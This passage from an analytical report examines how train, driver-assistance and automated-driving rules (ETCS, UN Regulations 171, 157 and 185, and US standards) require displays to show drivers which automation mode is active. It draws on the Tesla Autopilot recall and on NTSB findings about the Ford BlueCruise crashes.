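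Similarly, ERA tells drivers that they are not responsible for the train's movements during automatic driving, but that they must still comply with any speed restriction lower than the one on the screen if the signaller or a document has informed them of it. A driver who remembers only the first instruction could know which mode is active and still let the train go too fast.

A driver who knows the active mode can still make mistakes in it. In staff responsible and shunting modes, the driver has to obey lineside signals, as on a train without ETCS, and can misread one for the same reasons, according to a 2012 article in the trade magazine SIGNAL+DRAHT. An incident in staff responsible mode is therefore weak evidence of mode confusion unless investigators establish which mode the driver believed was active.

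In the manufacturers' own safety work, UNISIG's *Functional Safety Analysis of ETCS DMI for ETCS Auxiliary Hazard* (2021) traces what could happen if the display gave false information or the driver entered the wrong data, and calculates how rare such failures need to be. It expressly leaves out whether the display is ergonomically suitable, which is reasonable for a study of equipment failures, so it does not show how well drivers understand the symbols.

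### The American alternative

In the US, Appendix E to part 236 of the Federal Railroad Administration's regulations covers processor-based train control, including the positive train control systems that prevent collisions and overspeeding. The text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 236*, requires designers to give operators "timely feedback" on the system's automated actions and the reasons for them, to warn operators before they have to act, and to present information that accurately represents or predicts the system's state. Unlike the European rules, it doesn't prescribe a mode symbol, and it doesn't use the word "mode".

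The duty to give reasons requires more than a mode symbol. When ETCS brakes, it shows a symbol in area C9, but the symbol is the same for the service brake and the emergency brake and does not give the cause. The driver has to infer the cause from the rest of the screen, for example from an acknowledgement request that is still flashing. ETCS sometimes gives the reason in words, such as "SR distance exceeded" when a train has run too far in staff responsible mode. Appendix E would make such explanations standard.

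Some of the appendix is prescriptive. It limits a group of displays to seven colours, sets a minimum contrast, requires more than one positive action to operate safety-critical controls, and asks designers to ensure that operators need to remember no more than three "chunks" of information at a time. It also requires designers to analyse the operator's task beforehand and to test decision aids for measurable benefits. These rules address legibility and workload, but they would not stop two manufacturers from using the same picture for different modes, so a driver moving between their locomotives would have to learn both.

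### One set of symbols, slow to change

A common set of symbols suits train drivers, who may move between manufacturers' trains and across borders. It also avoids the inconsistent wording that Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found, and it works across languages. The UN rules on automated driving in cars also prescribe a symbol.

Drivers still have to be taught what the common symbols mean. ERA produced the first version of its handbook in 2020 because it found that no harmonized manual for using ETCS existed. The symbols had been mandatory for years by then, so drivers could see the same symbol in two countries and get different explanations of it. The screen also isn't identical everywhere. RSSB's *ERTMS/ETCS DMI National Requirements* adds British rules for displaying speeds in miles per hour.

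Fixing the mode symbol by law makes revision slow. A conference abstract, *Introducing Automatic Train Operation to ETCS*, announced that the next update of Baseline 3 would include automatic driving, with a mode separate from full supervision. The mode arrived only with the Baseline 4 specifications of 2023, and a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex was still adding procedures for testing the new equipment. The delay had little to do with the symbol, because automatic train operation needed new equipment on trains and beside the track. But a manufacturer that found a clearer way to show "Entering FS" could not simply adopt it, whereas an aircraft maker could adopt a clearer annunciator.

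One recital in an earlier version of the EU rules, reproduced by Lexaris, calls for stable specifications to protect what railways have already spent on trains and track. But the next calls on ERA to specify, as early as possible, additional information for the display to improve drivers' ergonomics.

For trains, uniformity is probably worth the delay. Railways replace their equipment slowly in any case, and a driver who misreads an unfamiliar symbol may be carrying several hundred passengers. But this holds only if the symbols are right from the start, because a confusing one would appear in every cab and take years to remove. Testing with drivers is therefore more important under a prescriptive rule than under the American one.

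### The six questions applied to the ETCS display

1. *Which states count as modes?* Nearly all the active modes have a symbol of their own, though the handbook's table has none for isolation, in which the driver has cut out the ETCS equipment. Requests for acknowledgement give notice of some coming changes, and the ATO has its own indications.

2. *Must the indication be continuous?* Yes. The symbol stays in area B7 while the mode is active.

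3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* Yes. A request and an active mode have different symbols in different places, so pressing the button too briefly does not produce the symbol for the new mode.

4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* Yes, and when a change gives the driver more responsibility, the driver generally has to acknowledge it. In some cases the train brakes if the driver does not. A change to full supervision requires only the new symbol.

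5. *How distinct must modes look?* The specification fixes the picture and its position for every manufacturer. Some differences within a mode, such as "Entering FS", depend on text.

6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* UNISIG's safety analysis excludes the question. The acknowledgement checks each driver's response in service, but a driver can pass that check without understanding the mode.

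## Driver assistance in cars: UN Regulation 171 and the United States

Since September 2024, UN Regulation 171 has required cars with driver assistance to show the driver whether the system is active or on stand-by. The regulation does not specify a symbol for either mode or where on the dashboard it should appear, so each manufacturer designs its own display. The United States has no federal rule requiring this. Car drivers rarely get training on a particular model, so they depend on the display more than pilots or train drivers do.

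The regulation covers Level 2 systems, and authorities in the countries that apply it check compliance during type approval. Systems that manufacturers were already selling prompted the rule, rather than any single accident. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), explains that these systems went beyond what an older steering regulation allowed. It also warns that drivers supervise a good system less over time and may come to mistake it for automated driving.

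### Off, stand-by and active

The driver switches the system from off to on by a deliberate action. When on, the system is either active or in stand-by mode, and stand-by mode is either passive or inactive.

| Mode | What the system is doing | Status the driver must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Cannot assist | None |
| On: stand-by, inactive | Not assisting, because it is outside its limits or some condition prevents it | Stand-by |
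| On: stand-by, passive | Not assisting, although nothing prevents it | Stand-by |
| On: active | Assisting | Active |

Each feature of the system can have its own mode. For example, roadworks might hide the lane markings while a car is steering itself along a motorway. If the steering feature detects that it has reached its limits, it must go to stand-by and notify the driver immediately, but the speed control may stay active. A single "on" lamp would then mislead the driver, because the car would be holding its speed without steering.

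The required display distinguishes fewer modes than the tree of modes does. When the system is on stand-by, the driver would probably want to know whether it could start assisting again, but the passive and inactive modes can look the same. The driver may also have to infer that the system is off from a missing symbol. It is unclear, too, whether stand-by is an armed mode. The regulation requires a deliberate action to switch the system from off to on, and to resume speed control after the driver has braked, but it sets no general rule for going from stand-by to active.

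These rules would have partly helped in Degani's driving incident, in which cruise control resumed after he had forgotten about it. Under Regulation 171, speed control also resumes after the driver overrides it with the accelerator, and the system may count as active throughout. A display showing that the system was still active would have given Degani the information he lacked, if he had looked at it. However, the regulation does not cover cruise control alone, because cruise control does not steer.

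### What the display must do

Six paragraphs contain the main duties on mode awareness.

| Paragraph | Duty |
|---|---|
| 5.1.2 | The manufacturer must have strategies to ensure mode awareness and avoid overreliance |
| 5.5.2.4 | The controls and displays must not cause mode confusion with the car's other systems |
| 5.5.4.1.1 | The system must inform the driver of stand-by and active status, manoeuvres, limits, failures and any action the driver needs to take |
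| 5.5.4.1.2 | Messages must be unambiguous and timely, and must not confuse |
| 5.5.4.1.5 | Messages must encourage the driver to understand the system's state and capabilities and the driver's own tasks |
| 5.5.4.1.7 | The overall status must be unambiguously distinguishable from that of any automated driving system in the car |

Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the manufacturer to "ensure mode awareness". The manufacturer demonstrates this by meeting the duties in 5.5.4, on driver information and monitoring, so an authority can approve a car without measuring whether drivers know which mode is active.

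The last duty addresses the most dangerous mistake, which is confusing driver assistance with automated driving. A driver who does this may stop watching the road while the system still needs supervision. The duty applies only to cars that have both systems. In a car with driver assistance alone, the manufacturer must prevent the same mistake through clear messages and through manuals and videos that do not exaggerate what the system can do.

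The regulation is more specific about other displays. The car must show the speed limit "continuously", a word that does not appear in the requirement to show the system's status. The only picture in the display rules shows an example of the request to put hands back on the wheel. The introduction treats the lack of uniformity as a problem and calls for a common standard for modes, messages and signals, so that drivers can move safely between manufacturers' cars.

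Driver monitoring is a second safeguard. Above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. It must intensify the warning within three more seconds, and within another five it must tell the driver to take control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the intensified warning. Up to 18 seconds can therefore pass between the driver looking away and the car beginning to stop, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 650 metres. Time spent looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away, so a driver has to be able to read the mode at a glance.

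### Hands-free driving and the amendments

The original regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If a driver let go, the system had five seconds to issue a request to take hold again, or ten if it could confirm that the driver was watching the road. The regulation deferred the clauses on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, such as changing lanes to overtake. The 01 series of amendments (United Nations, 2025) allowed both on motorways.

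The 02 series goes further. Countries adopted it in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Governments have six months to object to such amendments, so the series could not take effect before late December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway stated a reservation in January. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but thought that extending hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

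China and Norway also asked whether anyone had first evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply explains why the amendments came so quickly, but does not show that drivers were coping with the systems already approved.

Another proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars approved under the 01 series omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Norway asked what safety benefit the idea had, and France thought it belonged only in the 02 series. The working group amended the proposal and sent it to a vote in November 2026.

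Norway's concern matters for displays because a hand on the wheel reminds drivers that they are still driving, much as the foot pedal in Sellen and colleagues' experiment reminded people that they were in typing mode. When drivers can let go, the display has to show that they must still supervise the car even though it is steering itself.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested whether the wording on displays could help users understand the systems. They showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute videos of displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off", followed in most cases by a short reminder of the user's role. The other group saw marketing-style names, such as "Pilot Cruise", without reminders. Both groups saw the same icons and colours.

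The descriptive group answered 73 per cent of the questions about their role correctly, and the other group 50 per cent. The difference was especially large for hands-free driver assistance, perhaps because people find it odd to be responsible for driving while not holding the wheel. However, the descriptive group was not significantly better at identifying which activities, such as watching a film, each system allowed. The participants also watched videos instead of driving, and the effects of the names and the reminders cannot be separated. Still, the result suggests that a common symbol alone would leave many drivers unsure of their role, and Regulation 171 prescribes neither a symbol nor a name.

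China is not bound by the UN regulation. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing that standard. The two rules may still differ on where drivers can let go of the wheel, because China later objected that "highway-like" roads did not fit its road classification.

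### The six questions applied to Regulation 171

1. *Which states count as modes?* The driver must be told about stand-by and active modes, for individual features as well as the whole system. The display need not distinguish passive from inactive stand-by or show that the system is off.

2. *Must the indication be continuous?* Not expressly. A manufacturer would struggle to justify a status message that vanished while the system was still active, but Regulation 157, on automated driving, removes the doubt by requiring a constant signal.

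3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* In effect, yes. "Active" means that the system is providing assistance, not just that the driver has requested it. If a failure makes the system unavailable, a driver who tries to switch it on must get a notice.

4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* It must notify the driver immediately when it goes to stand-by on detecting that it has exceeded its limits, and warn in advance if it detects that it is approaching them. A sound or vibration is mandatory only in some situations, for example when the car starts to drift across a lane marking because the system has reached its limits.

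5. *How distinct must modes look?* Driver assistance must be unambiguously distinguishable from automated driving. The regulation fixes no symbol, colour, position or name for the modes.

6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* The manufacturer demonstrates compliance to the approval authority, which reviews the design and tests the car. The display duties set no pass mark for drivers' understanding, and the introduction concedes that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers understand the information materials.

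### The gap in the American standard

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars against federal safety standards. One of these, *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays* (eCFR, 49 CFR 571.101), applies only to the items in its two tables, such as turn signals, high beams, tyre pressure warnings and cruise control. The tables do not list driver assistance. The standard governs the design of any listed controls and indicators in a car, but does not itself require cars to have them.

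A manufacturer can therefore choose any symbol or word for driver assistance, or display nothing. The standard mainly keeps such a display from interfering with other indications. The display's colour must not keep the driver from recognizing a listed warning light. If the display shares screen space with certain warnings, such as low tyre pressure, the warning must replace it for as long as the fault lasts. A car could comply even while a tyre warning hid the only indication that the car was steering itself.

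Voluntary guidance is more demanding. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2022), published by the AAA Foundation, the research charity set up by the American motoring organization AAA, recommends showing clearly and continuously whether the system is on, off or available, and when it activates or disengages. It recommends pictures and standard symbols over text, and sound or touch to redirect the driver's attention in critical situations. It also recommends telling drivers why they have to take over, as the American train rules do for automated actions. The recommendations are based on a review of 96 papers, but most of these are about automated driving and used simulator or laboratory tests, so there is less evidence about driver assistance on real roads than the number of papers suggests.

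The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the magazine Consumer Reports rate driver assistance systems, but they sometimes assess the same car differently. The US Department of Transportation's policies on vehicle automation cover only Level 3 and above.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot, which combines cruise control that responds to traffic with Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, warned that drivers might "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". Drivers might also fail to stay ready to intervene, or not realize that Autosteer was operating where it worked less well.

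Only the first of these problems is confusion about which mode is active, and NHTSA's crash analysis gives some idea of its share. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides 467 crashes into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on a wet surface.
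- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer.

The third group is the most likely to include mode confusion. A driver who cancels Autosteer by turning the wheel hard, and does not notice that it is off, may expect the car to follow the next bend. But the category describes what happened to the system, and some of these drivers may have noticed the change and still lost control. The group's share, roughly a quarter of the crashes, is therefore better read as an upper estimate for this kind of confusion.

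The frontal crashes, in which 14 people died, look more like cases of inattention. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 of them the driver had at least five seconds to react. These drivers may have known that Autopilot was active and expected it to deal with the hazard, in which case a clearer status symbol would have given them no new information.

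Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall and sent owners a software update. NHTSA said the update was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. It concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged had been too weak for such a permissive system, which left a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and what Autopilot could do. It then opened a second inquiry to determine whether the update was adequate.

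In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the company's newer Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). An override alone does not establish which mode the driver thought the car was in.

### Ford BlueCruise: two crashes in a known mode

Ford's BlueCruise has two driver assistance modes, each with its own icon. In the hands-required mode, the car monitors the driver's gaze and grip on the wheel. In the hands-free mode, available only on certain motorways and at up to 80 mph, it monitors gaze alone. The system can change modes by itself, for example switching from hands-free to hands-required if the driver accelerates past 80 mph.

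In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the investigation.

The San Antonio driver appears to have known which mode was active. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required and displayed an alert, and both times he put his hands on the wheel within two seconds. He told police after the crash that BlueCruise had been engaged. The problem was that he was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and in the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the road for only one second in total, in three short glances.

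The car classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Its distraction timer ran for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset it. Regulation 171 sets the same two figures as limits, but also requires a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away. The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP is stricter, since it treats drivers as distracted if they look away for ten seconds within any thirty. The NTSB estimated that this driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

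He may still have misunderstood what the mode could do. The car was travelling at about 75 mph, and Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false alarms could make the car brake for signs or bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, and the mode icons did not show it. As with the autopilot's "Vertical Speed" mode, one name covered two behaviours. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle have responded, but Ford did not expect it to recognize a stationary vehicle reliably at that speed in the dark.

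The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. The evidence is fairly good for the San Antonio crash, although a prompt response to an alert does not show that a driver knows about the 65 mph limit. It is much weaker for the Philadelphia crash, where investigators could not interview the driver and found no evidence of how well she knew BlueCruise. She was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Those facts are enough to explain her failure to respond, but they do not rule out confusion about the mode.

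Some drivers misjudge their role. In a survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their driver assistance as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across three manufacturers. Such drivers may read the mode's name correctly and still misunderstand who is responsible. Words such as "supervise and correct", which Czupi and Shi used in their reminders, address that misunderstanding more directly than an icon does.

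None of the six new recommendations the NTSB made in March 2026 calls for a clearer mode display:

- The transport department should issue guidelines on driver assistance, covering driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and how the system works with other safety features.
- NHTSA should require better monitoring of drivers, automatic notice of crashes to manufacturers, and recording of what the assistance system was doing.
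- Ford should improve its monitoring of drivers' gaze, require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit speeding.

Ford told CNN that it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that the investigation had found no equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles using Ford's BlueCruise system (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

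The NTSB recommends that cars record when driver assistance was available, when it engaged, when it did not engage despite a driver's request, and what alerts it gave. These data could help future investigators separate mode confusion from inattention. For example, if the system did not engage when requested and the driver then let go of the wheel, that would suggest the driver believed it was active. Federal rules do not require manufacturers to record any of this, and in the San Antonio crash the module that controlled BlueCruise saved no data about the collision.

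## Automated driving: UN Regulations 157 and 185

A driver using driver assistance must keep watching the road, so one who misreads the display may still see the car drifting and correct it. In automated driving, the driver may be watching a film, so if they wrongly believe the system is active, nobody is driving. If they look up after five seconds at 130 km/h, the car has travelled about 180 metres with no one in control. A driver who makes the opposite mistake, watching the road while the car drives itself, loses little more than some convenience.

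UN Regulation 157, the UN's first rule for automated driving, prescribes part of the display. Regulation 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, cover many more kinds of vehicle and rely more on the manufacturer's safety case. A UN forum adopted the latter two in June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force.

### A driver who may look away but not sleep

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. That version's introduction mentions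 no accident and describes the display rules as a way to prevent misunderstanding and misuse.

The driver has to stay ready to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system must demand a takeover. It must also confirm, from at least two signs such as blinking or head movements, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver immediately and demands a takeover within another 15 seconds. The car normally waits at least ten seconds after that demand before it starts to stop by itself.

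A driver who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could therefore travel for 55 seconds, nearly two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. That is about three times the 18 seconds possible under Regulation 171. The longer time is tolerable because an automated system has to handle whatever happens in the meantime, which it can do only while active.

### What paragraph 6.4.2 requires

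When the system becomes active, the car must show this with a dedicated optical signal in two parts:

- a steering wheel or vehicle with an added "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol from UN Regulation 121, which covers the marking of controls and indicators in cars
- an "easily perceptible" indication in the driver's peripheral vision, near the line of sight to the road ahead, for example on the instrument panel or the rim of the steering wheel

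The signal must remain constant while the system operates normally. When the system demands a takeover, at least the peripheral indication must change, for example by flashing or turning a different colour.

The peripheral indication is for drivers who, like many of the pilots described earlier, don't look at the symbol that identifies the mode. But the regulation defines the indication's position relative to the view through the windscreen. A driver looking down at a phone may have the steering wheel at the edge of vision, or out of sight, and will depend on sound and vibration.

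The letters only partly solve the problem of inconsistent vocabulary, because a car may also have an "AUTO" setting for its headlights or air conditioning. Pairing them with a picture of a steering wheel or vehicle makes the meaning clearer. The regulation still does not specify the colour or exact position, whereas the European train rules specify the picture and its place on the screen.

The regulation is stricter than the aircraft rules about failed requests. If the driver tries to activate the system when it is unavailable, the car must show this at least visually, while the FAA only recommends making a failed selection apparent. Noticing a failed request matters more in a car because a driver who thinks the system is on may pick up a book.

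### One drive, from activation to takeover

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to watch a film on the car's central screen. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, and the road and weather must be suitable. The system must also have completed its self-check and have no relevant fault. The signals below are one design that would comply.

| When | What the system does | What the driver sees, hears or feels |
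|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Refuses, because the self-check is incomplete | A message that the system is unavailable |
| Driver tries again a minute later | Starts driving | A wheel symbol with "AUTO", and a steady light on the wheel rim |
| Twenty minutes later | Detects unexpected roadworks and demands a takeover | The light flashes, a chime sounds, the film stops, and a picture shows hands on a wheel |
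| Within 4 seconds of the demand | Keeps driving and escalates the demand | A stronger warning, with vibration |
| Driver takes the wheel and looks ahead | Switches off | The light and the picture disappear |
| If the driver does not respond, at least 10 seconds after the demand | Starts to bring the car to a stop | A more urgent signal, such as flashing red, with sound or vibration |

Stopping the film is probably one of the most effective signals, because it interrupts what the driver is watching. It works only on the car's own displays, not on a phone.

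If the driver does not respond, a car that stays at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds after the takeover demand. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the system should normally aim for, takes about another 160 metres. When the system cannot continue past a point known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, it must demand a takeover early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, that means more than 500 metres before the exit. For unexpected roadworks, the system only has to make the demand when it detects them. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

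Under Regulation 157, a driver who brakes without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off, whereas braking in an ordinary car cancels the cruise control. The system keeps steering and, if the driver pressed the brake firmly enough, issues a takeover demand. This prevents the car from being left with nobody steering. However, the driver then controls the speed while the system controls the direction, and the driver has to work this out from the takeover signals.

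### A light that goes out

The regulation requires an "optical warning signal" when the system switches off. It defines this signal as the disappearance of the one showing that the system is active.

With this choice, a failed lamp or screen looks the same as when the system is off, so the driver is likely to take over, which is the safer mistake. If there were a separate "manual" lamp and it failed, a driver who had learned to wait for it to light before taking over might keep watching a film.

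But people notice a new signal more readily than the absence of one, such as the missing blue words on the A320's annunciator. Regulation 157 therefore also requires a sound when the system switches off, unless this follows a takeover demand that already included a sound.

That exception spares a driver who has just responded from hearing another chime, but it covers a moment when confusion seems quite likely. During a takeover demand, the system may switch off as soon as it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel in response and is attentive, without the driver pressing anything. Someone who takes the wheel as a precaution, glances at the road and expects the car to carry on may have taken over without realizing it, and the only sign would be that the light and the picture disappear. A short, distinctive sound at every handover would cover this case with little drawback.

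Two other rules make confusion less likely. To switch the system off with the button, the driver must have control of the steering, and the button must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically change to any function that continuously steers or controls speed. Without this rule, a car could switch from automated driving to driver assistance, making the driver responsible for watching the road, and hardly feel any different. Regulation 157 allows some steering help to fade out as the driver gets used to steering again.

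### Equivalent designs

Paragraph 6.4.4 lets a manufacturer depart from the examples in the display rules if its own design is adequate and "equally perceptible". The manufacturer must support this with documented evidence. A technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority, then assesses the evidence.

The regulation explicitly gives the light on the wheel rim, the flashing or change of colour, and the design of the takeover picture as examples, so manufacturers can use other designs. It lists "A", "AUTO" and the standard symbols as alternatives to choose from, so on a strict reading a manufacturer cannot replace them with a logo or a brand name. That would be a sensible limit, because manufacturers could still develop a more noticeable light, and drivers who change cars would find much the same symbol.

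The clause tests only whether drivers can perceive a signal equally well, not whether they understand it equally well. A bright purple band across the dashboard might pass easily even if half the drivers who saw it did not recognize it as a signal.

### The log

The car must also record whether the driver or the automated system was driving. Its data storage system logs each activation and deactivation of the automated system, takeover demand, emergency manoeuvre and automatic stop. For many of these it also records the reason, such as whether the driver ended automated driving with the button or by steering, braking or accelerating. The automated system cannot become active unless the data storage system is working.

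Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. If several events have the same time, the record must preserve their order, so an investigator can tell whether a driver took over just before or just after a collision. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering. In cars and vans, the data must also remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash-test regulations. According to a footnote, 2,500 time-stamped entries correspond to about six months of use.

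The log records which mode was active, but not which mode the driver believed was active. It can still provide strong evidence of confusion. For example, an investigator could combine the log with other vehicle data to find that nobody touched the steering for four seconds after the system switched off, and then look into why.

The 2023 list has no entry for a refused activation, which would hamper such an inquiry. If a driver pressed the button, missed the refusal message and stopped watching the road, there would be no record of the request. The NTSB wants cars to record such requests for driver assistance. The list also has no separate reason for a system switching off because the driver took hold of the wheel during a takeover demand, the handover most likely to go unnoticed.

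### Regulation 185 and GTR 26

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the new framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to avoid fragmented national approaches and strengthen trust in the vehicles' safety.

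The forum needed two texts because countries regulate cars under two treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, while GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

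Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. Regulation 185 covers automated driving in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, including vehicles that need no driver. No single dashboard could suit all these vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafters responded by relying less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale.

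Much about the display depends on the word "while" in paragraph 6.2.2.1.4, which covers information for the user. If a car must inform the user "while" a condition holds, a message at the start might arguably be enough. In spring 2026, a proposal for the official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, sought to rule out this reading. It would explain "while" to mean that the car continuously presents enough information for a user to take over driving, and it lists ambient lighting, warning lights and changes in dashboard colour as possible means.

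The explanation would settle whether the indication must stay on, but it does not fit its own examples well. Blue light around the cabin can show that the car is driving itself, but it can hardly give a person enough information to take over. Under Regulation 157, the same light could serve as the peripheral indication, but the car would still need the symbol. A driver who moved from a car with blue light to one with green would at least find a familiar symbol in both.

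The guidance also introduces no new requirements, and only the regulations are authoritative, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* notes of an earlier draft. The forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027. A manufacturer could still argue for a different reading of "while", but it would have to persuade an approval authority that had the guidance available.

### Proposals from autumn 2026

Experts were already proposing changes to the new texts in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a set of proposals on handovers from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group. Several would bring the new rules closer to Regulation 157.

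| Subject | Regulation 157 | Proposal for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals during a handover | Light, plus sound or vibration; stronger within 4 seconds, with vibration | Light, plus sound or vibration, until the handover ends; stronger if the user does not respond in the expected time |
| Films and other activities on the car's screens | Stop at the takeover demand | Stop when the handover begins |
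| User does not take over | Car starts to stop, normally after at least 10 seconds | System cancels the handover when the available time runs out, and moves to a safer state |
| Evidence that the user is ready | Hands on the wheel, and gaze or head position | A position from which the user can operate the controls, suitable gaze, and an appropriate response |
| Notice of a cancelled handover | No equivalent | Prompt notice, with the reason |

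The proposed notice of a cancelled handover is the most important of these for mode awareness. Another part of the same proposal would let the system cancel the handover and keep driving if a user asks to take over but never properly takes the controls. The user may then believe the request succeeded. The crew of the USS John S. McCain made a similar mistake when they did not realize that control had moved to another console. A notice that gives the reason for the cancellation would correct the user's belief and tell them what to do differently next time.

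A related proposal would have the system reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely. This should make handovers smoother, but for a few seconds neither "automated" nor "manual" would be an accurate label. The proposed signals would at least tell the user that a handover was under way. The same group wants to clarify that an early notice to get ready does not start the handover. The display would then need to distinguish a notice to prepare from a request to take control, or users might take the wheel too soon or too late.

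The proposals may take years to become law. A new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Its programme includes common interface designs and switching between automated driving and driver assistance. The United Kingdom has also noted that Regulation 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and has asked how authorities should assess the duties to inform users. Japan has proposed lamps to show that a car is driving itself, but these are meant for other road users, not the car's operator.

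Text summarized in GlobalAutoRegs would make records of the system's activation and deactivation readable on the vehicle's own display, with restrictions on access to the times. A driver or police officer could then check, without special equipment, whether the driver or the system had been driving. This would help only after the event, but it is one of the few provisions in these rules that would let operators check their memory of which mode was active.

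### The American position

The United States helped draft and supported GTR 26, but has no binding federal rule based on it. In January 2026 NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft, including on possible conflicts with American safety standards and effects on innovation. Once the forum establishes a global regulation, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it. A party that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing. The agreement therefore obliges the United States to consider a rule on automated driving displays, but not to adopt one.

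For now American manufacturers have voluntary guidance. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, recommends that a vehicle be able to indicate, at a minimum, that the automated system is:

- functioning properly
- engaged
- unavailable
- malfunctioning
- asking the driver to take over

This short list covers most of the states that Regulation 157 requires a car to show, including when the system is unavailable, which a driver might otherwise miss. But the list is not binding, and it does not specify a symbol or require a continuous signal. NHTSA is updating the guidance. In July 2026 it opened a consultation that will run for at least a year. The human-machine interface is one of about fifteen possible chapters.

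China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer selling the same car in all three markets may therefore face a detailed Chinese rule, a broad UN rule and American advice.

### Can anyone measure "unambiguous"?

Regulation 157 requires an "unambiguous indication" that the system is active. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to the technical service, but the display rules do not specify how many drivers have to understand the signal or how to measure this.

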